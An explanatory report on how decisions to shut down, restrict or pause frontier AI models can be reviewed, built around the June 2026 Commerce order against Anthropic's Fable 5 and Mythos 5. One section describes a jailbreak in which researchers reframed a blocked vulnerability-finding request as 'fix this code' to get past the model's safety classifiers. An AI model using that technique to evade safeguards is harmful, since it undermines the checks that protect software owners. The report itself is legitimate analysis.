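# Reviewing decisions to shut down, restrict or pause frontier AI systems

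## What kinds of decision are at issue, and what does it mean to review one?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. A small number of companies build such models, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A model consists of its weights, a vast set of numbers learned from data during training, and its architecture, the program structure that uses them. Most customers never hold the weights. They send requests over the internet to data centres that the developer or a cloud partner runs, and receive answers back. Whoever controls that service can therefore cut off all users at once or only some of them. A developer that publishes its weights gives up most of this control, because copies on other people's machines keep working.

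Developers often take models out of use, mostly for commercial reasons, but a government can also order them to. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, and the company shut both off for every customer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). People who lose a model, or who think a dangerous one is still running, may want a review, which is the lawyers' term for an examination of the decision by someone other than the decision-maker.

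### Retirement, restriction and pause

Retirement is a developer's permanent withdrawal of a model from use. In Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a running list for customers, a "deprecated" model still works but has a retirement date, and requests to a "retired" model fail. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. On 23 November 2026, it told users of Claude Opus 4.5 that it would retire the model on 22 January 2027, exactly 60 days later. Developers usually retire models because of cost. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the expense and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with the number Anthropic serves.

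A retirement can be reversed only if the developer keeps the model's weights. In the same statement, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so that it could bring old models back. Claude Opus 3, which left service on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Once a developer has destroyed every copy of the weights, no reviewer can restore the model. The developer would have to train a new one and could not count on getting the same result, so a challenge that aims to save the model has to come before the deletion. Anthropic's promise guards against this only for its own models, and it may lapse if the company ceases to exist.

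AI developers use the word "retire" loosely, as the case of OpenAI's GPT-4o shows. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the model in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after users objected strongly. OpenAI (2026) later announced a second withdrawal for 13 February 2026, by which time only 0.1% of users were choosing GPT-4o on a given day. This withdrawal applied to ChatGPT, but software developers could still reach the model through the API, which lets other programs call it, so OpenAI had narrowed access rather than ended it.

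A restriction limits who may use a model or what it may do. The June order was on its face a restriction, since it applied only to foreign nationals. Access came back in stages. A letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), restored access to Mythos 5 for named organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. A second letter, of 30 June, lifted the remaining controls after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Other restrictions concern uses. Minnesota, for example, has banned AI tools that add realistic nudity to a picture of a person, with a penalty of $500,000 per violation. Whoever imposed a restriction can lift it with a letter or a software change, but users can't recover the working days they lost.

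A pause is a temporary halt to training, testing, internal use or release. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training in 2026. When a developer pauses training, customers keep everything they already had, and outsiders may not know about it. The developer can resume later, having lost mainly time. Ending a pause may be harder to undo than starting one, because the company can take a released model offline again but cannot reverse damage the model did in the meantime.

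### Who decides, and who might review

In principle, a court, a regulator, an independent auditor, a legislature or the decision-maker's own board could examine any of these decisions. Most of the public examples are court cases. *'Way out of line': The US government is being sued* (Hale, 2026) reported on 24 June that the US government faced a lawsuit over the order to Anthropic. *"Stop calling it safe": Florida seeks temporary injunction on OpenAI* (Stan, 2026) covers a case about a developer's decisions, in which Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court in September 2026 to stop OpenAI building new models without independent guardrails.

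| Who might review | A developer decides | A government decides |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Florida's request for an injunction against OpenAI, which Stan reported | The lawsuit over the June 2026 order, which Hale reported |
| Regulator | (empty) | (empty) |
| Independent auditor | (empty) | (empty) |
| Legislature | (empty) | (empty) |
| The decider's own board or leadership | OpenAI's restoration of GPT-4o in 2025 | The Commerce Department's withdrawal of its own order |

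An empty cell means that there is no clear public example, not that the law bars such a review. A board may examine a pause without announcing it, and a legislature can hold hearings on a shutdown at any time. Both cases in the bottom row are reconsideration rather than outside review, because the organisation that made the decision changed it itself. OpenAI credits user feedback for the return of GPT-4o and does not mention its board.

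The two lawsuits in the top row seek opposite things. A challenger to the June order wants the models back on, while Florida wants OpenAI to stop doing something it has chosen to continue. A larger case like Florida's followed in November 2026, when four nonprofits sued five developers to freeze frontier development (Nagle 2026, *Just the Docs*). They want training and deployment of the next generation of models to stop until the companies prove that the technology is under human control, according to UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models*, which relays a report by Al Jazeera. Others who favor restrictions could complain that a pause came too late or that a government lifted an order too soon. Somebody who thought Fable 5 dangerous, for example, would have had reason to challenge the letter of 30 June but not the order of 12 June.

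A challenger who thinks a government did too much has to ask a court for something different from one who thinks it did too little. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general US statute on court review of federal agencies, a court can "set aside" unlawful agency action and "compel" action that an agency has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains that courts presume a decision not to take enforcement action is for the agency alone, unless the statute it enforces gives it guidelines to follow. It is therefore usually harder to challenge a government for doing too little.

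### What a reviewer may ask

Suppose an official orders a model offline because tests suggest it could help intruders break into a power grid's control systems. In a review of legality, the reviewer decides whether any statute gives the official that power over that model. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, US courts have decided this themselves rather than defer to the agency's reading of the statute. In a review of procedure, the reviewer checks whether the official took the steps the law requires, such as giving notice or hearing objections first.

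US courts also ask whether the official acted reasonably, but their review is limited. Under the APA's "arbitrary and capricious" standard, the agency must have examined the relevant data and must show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. The court considers only the reasons the agency gave and may not replace the agency's judgment with its own. Courts are sometimes particularly deferential to an agency's scientific or technical predictions, according to the Congressional Research Service, and a prediction that a model could bring down a power grid would fall into that category.

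English law makes a similar distinction. In a judicial review, the judge examines how a public body reached its decision, not whether the conclusion was right, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review*. If the body loses, it may be able to make the same decision again, as long as it does so lawfully. A developer could therefore win such a case and have its model lawfully taken offline again a month later.

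A fresh decision on the merits, usually called merits review, goes further. Australia has a well-developed version of it. *What decisions should be subject to merit review?* (1999), guidelines from the Administrative Review Council, which advised the Australian government, describes merits review as a process in which someone other than the original decision-maker reconsiders the facts, the law and the policy, and settles on the "correct and preferable" decision. The Council called this "stepping into the shoes" of the decision-maker. In the power-grid example, a merits tribunal would study the test results and decide for itself how dangerous the model was. It might agree with the original decision-maker about the danger and still conclude that restricting certain users would be better than a shutdown.

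The Council thought that anyone whose interests a decision is likely to affect should ordinarily be able to seek this kind of review. Its exceptions included decisions of high political content, such as those about national security or foreign relations. Even for these, it preferred that a minister certify each exclusion individually and lay the certificate before Parliament, so that one sensitive case would not prevent review of every decision under the same power. It thought decisions about granting a licence should be reviewable. An order like that of June 2026, which rested on national security but worked through a licence requirement, has features of both kinds of decision.

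### The terms that decide whether a case is heard

Many challenges fail before a judge reaches any of these questions. One reason is that the person suing lacks standing, which means a sufficient stake in the case. In a US federal court, the challenger must show a concrete injury, trace it to the defendant's conduct and show that a favourable ruling would probably remedy it. If a council fences off the only entrance to a shop, the shopkeeper has standing to challenge the fence, but a resident of another town who finds it ugly does not.

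An agency's action is final when the agency has finished deciding and legal consequences follow. A planning officer's signed letter refusing a house extension is final, but her remark over the phone that she will probably refuse it is not. ACUS's *Judicial Review of Agency Action*, a sourcebook from a federal body that studies administrative procedure, quotes section 704 of the APA, under which a court can review only "final agency action" where no other statute provides for review, and only if the challenger has no other adequate remedy in court.

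Ripeness overlaps with finality but concerns whether the dispute is ready for a judge. A court considers whether it can decide the issues now and whether waiting would cause the parties hardship. A café owner who sues while the council is still considering a ban on pavement tables is too early. His dispute is ripe once a rule requires him to remove the tables or pay a fine.

A case can also come too late. It is moot if the dispute has ended before the court rules, as when a tenant sues to have her heating restored and the landlord repairs the boiler for good before the hearing. Because some defendants stop just long enough to escape a judgment, courts normally want it to be "absolutely clear" that the conduct will not recur before they dismiss the case. The Congressional Research Service notes that some US appeals courts are readier to dismiss when the defendant who stopped is a government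 agency.

A stay suspends an order while a challenge to it goes on. If a town orders a bakery to close on Friday and a judge stays the order, the bakery can open on Saturday, even though the judge has not yet decided whether its kitchen is clean. In *Nken v. Holder*, a 2009 deportation case, the Supreme Court confirmed the four considerations that govern a stay: whether the applicant is likely to win, whether the applicant will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, how much a stay would harm others, and where the public interest lies. The Court also distinguished a stay from an injunction, which tells a person what to do or not to do. A stay can therefore help a developer that wants to escape a shutdown order, but a nonprofit that wants a developer to stop training needs an injunction, because there is no order to suspend.

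Courts do not grant such interim relief automatically. The developer xAI sued to block Minnesota's law on AI nudity tools and asked for temporary relief three days before the law took effect, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The court refused, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI appealed in September 2026.

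An ultra vires claim (Latin for "beyond the powers") is a claim that an official acted outside the authority given by a statute. It can be available even where ordinary APA review is not, but the Supreme Court allows it only when an agency has gone entirely beyond its powers and violated a specific prohibition in a statute. For example, a car owner would have this kind of claim if a parking warden towed the car from a private driveway when the statute governing wardens expressly forbade it, but not if the owner's only complaint was that the warden mismeasured the distance to a junction.

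### Why a company's own choice is different

Nearly all of these rules belong to public law, the law that governs how the state uses its powers. The APA applies, with some exceptions, to each "authority of the Government of the United States", so it does not cover private companies. An official who orders a model offline needs a legal power to do so, and a challenger can argue that the official lacked that power or misused it. A company needs no statute to switch off its own product, and its customers cannot have the decision set aside merely because it was hasty or badly reasoned.

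Public law can sometimes apply to the decisions of private organisations. English judicial review depends on "the exercise of a public function", a test that concerns the function and not the type of body, according to Ashurst's *Judicial Review*. It can therefore cover a private firm to which the state has contracted out public work, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *Judicial review* explains. US constitutional law has a comparable but strict test. The First Amendment's guarantee of free speech binds governments, and it binds a private body only in narrow circumstances, such as when that body performs a function "traditionally exclusively reserved to the State", according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck*. In that case, the U.S. Supreme Court (2019) held that a private operator of public-access television channels did not become part of the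 state simply by giving people a forum for speech. On that reasoning, a company's decisions about its chatbot would not come under the First Amendment merely because millions of people write and talk through it.

Someone who objects to a developer's choice therefore has to find a specific legal duty the developer owes, for example under a contract, a consumer-protection statute or the law of negligence. The four nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law. According to UA.News, they allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of their property, including computers. The judge in such a case has to decide whether the defendants broke that law, and can consider whether it was wise to continue training only as far as the law makes that relevant.

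A single shutdown can involve both kinds of law. The June order covered foreign nationals, but American customers also lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because Anthropic complied by switching the models off for everyone.

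## What happened when the US government ordered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both ran on the same model, which was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was for the general public. Anthropic had added classifiers to it, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking, and had set them to block many harmless requests as well, to leave a margin for error.

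A week earlier, on 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order on the release of such models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order set up a voluntary review, in which a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane. Officials had 60 days to design the tests for deciding which models the review covered, so it did not yet exist when Anthropic launched its models. In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic had nonetheless worked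 with the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute to test Fable 5's safeguards.

### The calls and the letter of 12 June

The government acted after researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Press accounts differ on how the finding reached officials. A White House official told WIRED that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on Friday 12 June. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Jassy had raised broader concerns about frontier models. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes both accounts and a Wall Street Journal report of a call that evening between Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei reportedly said, "This means we can't have the model out,"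 and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." If that report is accurate, Lutnick wanted a complete shutdown, although his order formally restricted only foreigners.

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time. It was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

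Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter, and News Times reprinted Bloomberg's report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered sending a model out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. A "foreign person" is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated outside the US. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and explained how to apply for a licence, but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

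Anthropic could still serve Americans under these terms. But it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, and it had about 90 minutes to comply, according to a later court complaint described in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It therefore switched both models off for everyone. The UK's AI Security Institute, which was still evaluating them, lost access too. An administration official told The Post that exempting even a G7 ally would be "completely illogical".

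Lutnick cited two legal provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of ECRA, allows Commerce to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The second, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), part of the EAR, allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick applied it worldwide, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not identify the military-intelligence use that concerned him. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis in the public record for worrying about foreign military intelligence, given the models' reported offensive abilities, but no precedent for using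 that worry to control access by every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do something its safeguards should block. David Sacks, formerly the White House AI czar, gave the administration's account of the Fable 5 jailbreak on X the day after the order. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had broken the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos 5. According to Tom's Hardware, officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, he refused, and the administration "reluctantly" imposed controls. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks's description of the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon".

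On the night of the order, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It described the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

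By 30 June, Anthropic had reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and added that Fable 5 had in one case also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

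Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's paper and believed she was the only outside expert who had. The researchers asked several models to look for weaknesses in open-source code with known flaws and in new code where they had planted flaws. Fable 5 declined, but it complied when they changed the request to "fix this code". Working by hand in several steps, the researchers then turned the results into scripts that tested the repairs. An attacker could in principle do something similar with other people's software, by comparing the repaired version with the original to find the weakness.

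Both sides therefore agree that Amazon got past a safeguard, but disagree about how much that mattered. A defender of the order could argue that the particular flaws Amazon found don't matter, because someone else might use the technique on software that only a Mythos-class model can break. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models does not fully answer this, since it covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. thezvi proposed a better test, in which someone would use Fable 5 and the "fix this code" technique to try to attack real, unpatched software with an exploitable flaw that Mythos had found and the weaker models could not. If they did no better than people using the weaker models, the jailbreak would have added little. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

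Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary who runs BIS, told a House hearing in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that work belonged to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce. Anthropic says researchers from the center tested Fable 5's safeguards as they stood before and after the incident, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Strong safeguards may still be too weak for a sufficiently dangerous model. But the center's view, if Anthropic reported it fairly, is hard to reconcile with Sacks's talk of a cyber weapon.

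It is less clear what Amodei refused to do. Anthropic's 12 June statement does not mention a request to withdraw the model. Even thezvi, who thought the government's technical case was nonsense, believed Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when officials asked, then argued with them afterwards.

### From the House letter to the end of the lawsuit

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. Three days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions, which appear in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The members asked what evidence supported the finding of risk, whether other public models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem before the order, and who in the administration could decide to restore access. They asked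 for a reply by 26 June.

The members asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and given public notice, which they understood section 4817 to require before Commerce identifies an emerging technology to control. Kessler told the July hearing that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but do not have to sign off on "is informed" letters. His answer explains how BIS handles such letters in general, but leaves open whether section 4817, the other provision Lutnick relied on, required more.

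On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, asked the federal district court in Washington, DC to set the order aside (*Legion LegalTech v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). It said it would also ask for a preliminary order to stop enforcement during the case. The company had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada, so the order would have affected them even if Anthropic had kept serving Americans. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", saying it could never regain the competitive position it was losing, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

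MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the government's authority under ECRA. Legion also argued that it was protected by the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute behind many US sanctions, which bars the government from controlling "informational materials". To win, Legion would also have had to show that it had standing only as a customer and overcome ECRA's bar on most APA review.

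Anthropic did not join the suit. It was in talks with Lutnick at the time and told reporters it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. According to Fortune (2026), co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction.

Reports disagree about when access came back. Tech Jacks Solutions put it at 18 June, but The Next Web found both models still offline on 24 June, and Anthropic dates the first approval to 26 June. A letter sent that day, before the withdrawal, allowed named organisations to use Mythos 5 (more than 100 US institutions, according to 9to5Mac) but left the controls on Fable 5 in place. Axios reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time".

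Lutnick withdrew the order on the evening of Tuesday 30 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). A licence was "no longer required" to export either model, and Cyber Security News quotes wording that extends this to releases to foreigners inside the United States. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. S&P Global later called the outcome a partial reversal, but that describes the letter of 26 June better than the letter of 30 June, which ended the licence requirement for both models.

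The withdrawal came with conditions. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick recorded three commitments from Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to consider reimposing the controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". He set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it acknowledged that the classifier would also block harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

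Legion voluntarily dropped its claims within days of the withdrawal, as Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July, so no court decided whether the order was lawful. If Legion had continued, the government could have argued that the case was moot.

Review under the executive order was still officially voluntary, but the episode had changed what that meant in practice. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's process.

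### Is access to a model an export?

Suppose a customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check a contract. Her prompt goes to a data centre in the United States, where the model computes a reply, and the text is sent back to her. To require a licence for this, the Commerce Department has to show that something in the exchange is covered by its export controls and has been exported.

An export ordinarily means sending or taking an item out of the country. The weights best fit the description of such an item, and Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself". Anthropic sending a copy of the weights to Toronto would look like an export, but the customer there never receives them.

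Even the weights were not clearly subject to export controls in June 2026. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had added certain model weights to the control list in January 2025, but Commerce announced that May that it would rescind the rule. Lutnick's letter applied to the "models" themselves, which Mayer Brown thinks would be a first. ECRA defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of some other item, and Lutnick did not say which item Fable 5 was necessary for.

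Commerce can also control what happens inside the United States. If an American manufacturer shows controlled blueprints to a French engineer at its office in Boston, the EAR treats this as an export to France, known as a deemed export. A deemed export occurs only if technology or source code is "released" to a foreign person, so Commerce also has to show that this happens when a foreigner uses Fable 5.

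That is hard to reconcile with BIS's past statements. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. Someone using Fable 5 sees its answers but never its weights, architecture or source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website at the end of June, according to Mayer Brown.

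In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access by foreigners. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that BIS does not yet have this power. That inference is reasonable, but the bill is only modest evidence for it, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

The order had its strongest legal basis when applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, because an engineer who works directly with the weights probably does receive a release. Rozenshtein warned that a control on the weights might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff in his second letter, but only for Mythos 5.

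Commerce's best reply is that giving access to a model may be equivalent to releasing its technology, if distillation can transfer the model's abilities. In distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of doing this. Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write human-readable source code and convert it into object code, which computers run. An expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the object code, slowly and imperfectly. The EAR still excludes object code from deemed exports, so handing it over does not count as a release of the source code. By the same reasoning, giving access to a model should not count as a release just because the model might be distilled.

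The comparison is persuasive in the case of foreigners inside the United States, where the deemed-export rule applies. For the customer in Toronto, Commerce would have to argue that something had actually left the country, and the cloud opinions matter more to that argument.

Another theory avoids the problem of release. Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers might themselves be technology. If Fable 5 wrote information that someone needed to build or operate a controlled hacking tool, that text would count as "information necessary" for a controlled item, and sending it to a foreign customer would clearly be a release. But most answers contain no such information. Lutnick's letter did not mention particular outputs, and answers that a model has not yet given look like the "potential access" that BIS has said is not a release.

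Rozenshtein argues that this theory would justify a total ban only if Commerce showed that Anthropic's guardrails could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. The order's legality would then depend on the facts that Sacks and Anthropic disputed.

Anthropic might also have invoked section 734.7 of the EAR, which excludes widely disseminated software from the rules. Harvard Law Review calls this exception "a plausible out". Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, but it is doubtful that this counts as wide dissemination, because none of them received a copy. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the one about release, in which Anthropic would stress that its users never obtain the technology. The exception hardly seems to cover Mythos 5, which went to a small group of partners.

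Commerce could fix part of its case for a future order. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control describing the technical features that make a model a concern, and place it in 0Y521, a holding category on its control list. Developers would then know before launch which models were covered. This would still not settle whether a person who types a question into a model has received an export.

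## Can a US court review a government order to shut down a model?

A US court can review a shutdown order, but how closely it can look depends on the statute behind the order. Lutnick based the June order on the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), and Congress has exempted most decisions under ECRA from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). To win, a challenger would have had to show that he plainly exceeded his powers or violated the Constitution, not just that he had thin evidence or gave no reasons.

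No court appears to have ruled on an order to take a frontier model offline. The closest precedent comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which excluded the company from military supply chains in March 2026. A court in California found the exclusion unlawful, and a court in Washington upheld it under a different statute.

### The bar on ordinary review

Under section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, functions exercised under ECRA "shall not be subject to" most of the APA, including section 553 and sections 701 to 706. Section 553 requires an agency to give notice and take public comments before making a rule. Sections 701 to 706 let people sue and set out the grounds on which they can win, including that the agency acted arbitrarily. The exemption has two exceptions, both concerning penalties.

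A leading decision on this clause, the Ninth Circuit's *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), concerned computer files for 3D-printing guns. In 2020, the State Department took the files off its list of controlled munitions, and the Commerce Department began regulating them under ECRA instead. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued both departments under the APA, and a district judge issued an injunction temporarily blocking the State Department's rule. The Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction by two votes to one and told the judge to dismiss the case.

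The State Department had acted under an older arms-export statute, under which the designation of defence articles "shall not be subject to judicial review". The majority held that this covered removing items from the list as well as adding them. It found that section 4821 just as clearly barred review of Commerce's rule. The dissenting judge, Robert Whaley, thought ECRA's exemption was irrelevant because the injunction covered only the State Department.

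Nobody can sue the federal government without its consent, a principle known as sovereign immunity. Section 702 of the APA gives that consent for challenges to agency action, but because of the exemption it does not apply to decisions under ECRA. The majority said Congress had therefore made those decisions "in effect, judicially unreviewable".

That phrase goes further than the case required. The states had brought only APA claims, so the court did not have to decide whether it could review a constitutional claim. Congress also worded the two statutes differently. It ruled out "judicial review" of munitions designations, but in ECRA it only listed sections of the APA that do not apply. A judge can follow that list in full and still hear a claim that does not depend on the APA.

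In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), the Ninth Circuit had accepted this point about an earlier export statute with a similar clause. It upheld the statute partly because courts could still hear constitutional claims and claims that the Commerce Secretary had exceeded his powers. Sovereign immunity does not normally block a request for an order against an official in such a case, because the law does not treat an official who acts without authority as acting for the government.

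ECRA's exemption would still have deprived Anthropic of its most natural arguments. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary, and under the APA a court could have set the order aside for that reason alone. The APA also normally requires an agency to acknowledge and justify a change in its position, but Lutnick's letter did not address BIS's published opinions that remote use of cloud software is not an export.

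### Claims that the official exceeded the statute

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered an ultra vires claim under ECRA in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022). Commerce had put a Chinese textile company on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations, over alleged forced labour by Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The company argued that Congress had not authorised Commerce to list anyone for human-rights abuses.

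Under the court's test, the challenger must have no other way to get the claim reviewed, and Congress must not have expressly barred the claim. The court denied the company a preliminary injunction because the company could not point to a clear and mandatory prohibition that Commerce had violated. Congress had let Commerce list foreign companies on national security and foreign policy grounds, and the court thought human-rights abuses abroad could fall within foreign policy.

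The Supreme Court took an equally strict view in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), in which Texas and a landowner challenged a licence to store nuclear waste. It compared an ultra vires claim to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game. It also said the claim is unavailable if Congress has foreclosed all other forms of review. The government would probably argue that ECRA does this. The better answer is that ECRA excludes only review under the APA, but a challenger would have to win that argument before a court would consider the order itself.

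To succeed against the June order, a challenger would have to identify a clear prohibition that Lutnick broke. The best candidate is section 4817, which the four House members believed required consultation and public notice. If consultation was mandatory, Lutnick seems to have broken the rule, since Kessler said there was no interagency review. But Lutnick also cited the regulation on military-intelligence end uses, and Commerce could argue that that regulation was enough by itself. A court might also decide that skipping a required step does not violate a "specific prohibition".

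The argument that access to a model is not an export would probably be harder to win. Most of the evidence for it comes from BIS's own rules and advisory opinions, but an ultra vires claim has to rest on a statute. Commerce could win with a doubtful reading of ECRA as long as it was not plainly wrong.

Legion LegalTech's argument from IEEPA would probably have failed, because Lutnick relied on ECRA, and IEEPA's express protection for informational materials limits only the powers that IEEPA itself grants. In 2020, a federal judge in Washington cited that protection when he blocked a Commerce Department ban on new downloads of TikTok, but Commerce had imposed that ban under IEEPA, which, unlike ECRA, has no exemption from the APA.

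### Due process and the evidence

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving anyone of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". Congress can restrict court review of statutory claims much more easily than review of constitutional ones. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that courts could not review a dismissed CIA employee's statutory claims but could review his constitutional claims, because Congress had not clearly barred them from doing so.

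*Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014) applied this to a national-security order against a business. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training site. After a review by CFIUS, the committee that examines foreign investment, President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them. Congress had barred judicial review of such orders, but the D.C. Circuit decided that the bar did not cover a claim about procedure. The court held that the government had to give Ralls notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond before depriving it of its property, but could keep the classified evidence secret.

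The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that the government can postpone notice and a chance to respond until after it acts only if it shows a specific need for urgency. A risk that a suspected terrorist group will move its money before the government can freeze it would qualify, but a general reference to national security would not. The D.C. Circuit applied a similar rule in August 2026 to Hesai, a company that the Defense Department had labelled a "Chinese military company".

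Anthropic had little of this protection in June. It says it received only verbal evidence, and it had about 90 minutes to comply. The government's best defence would be urgency, since someone could have used the jailbreak that night. It could also cite the meeting Commerce officials held with Anthropic's technical staff three days later. That meeting might count as a hearing after the fact, but only if the officials disclosed the unclassified evidence and were willing to change the decision.

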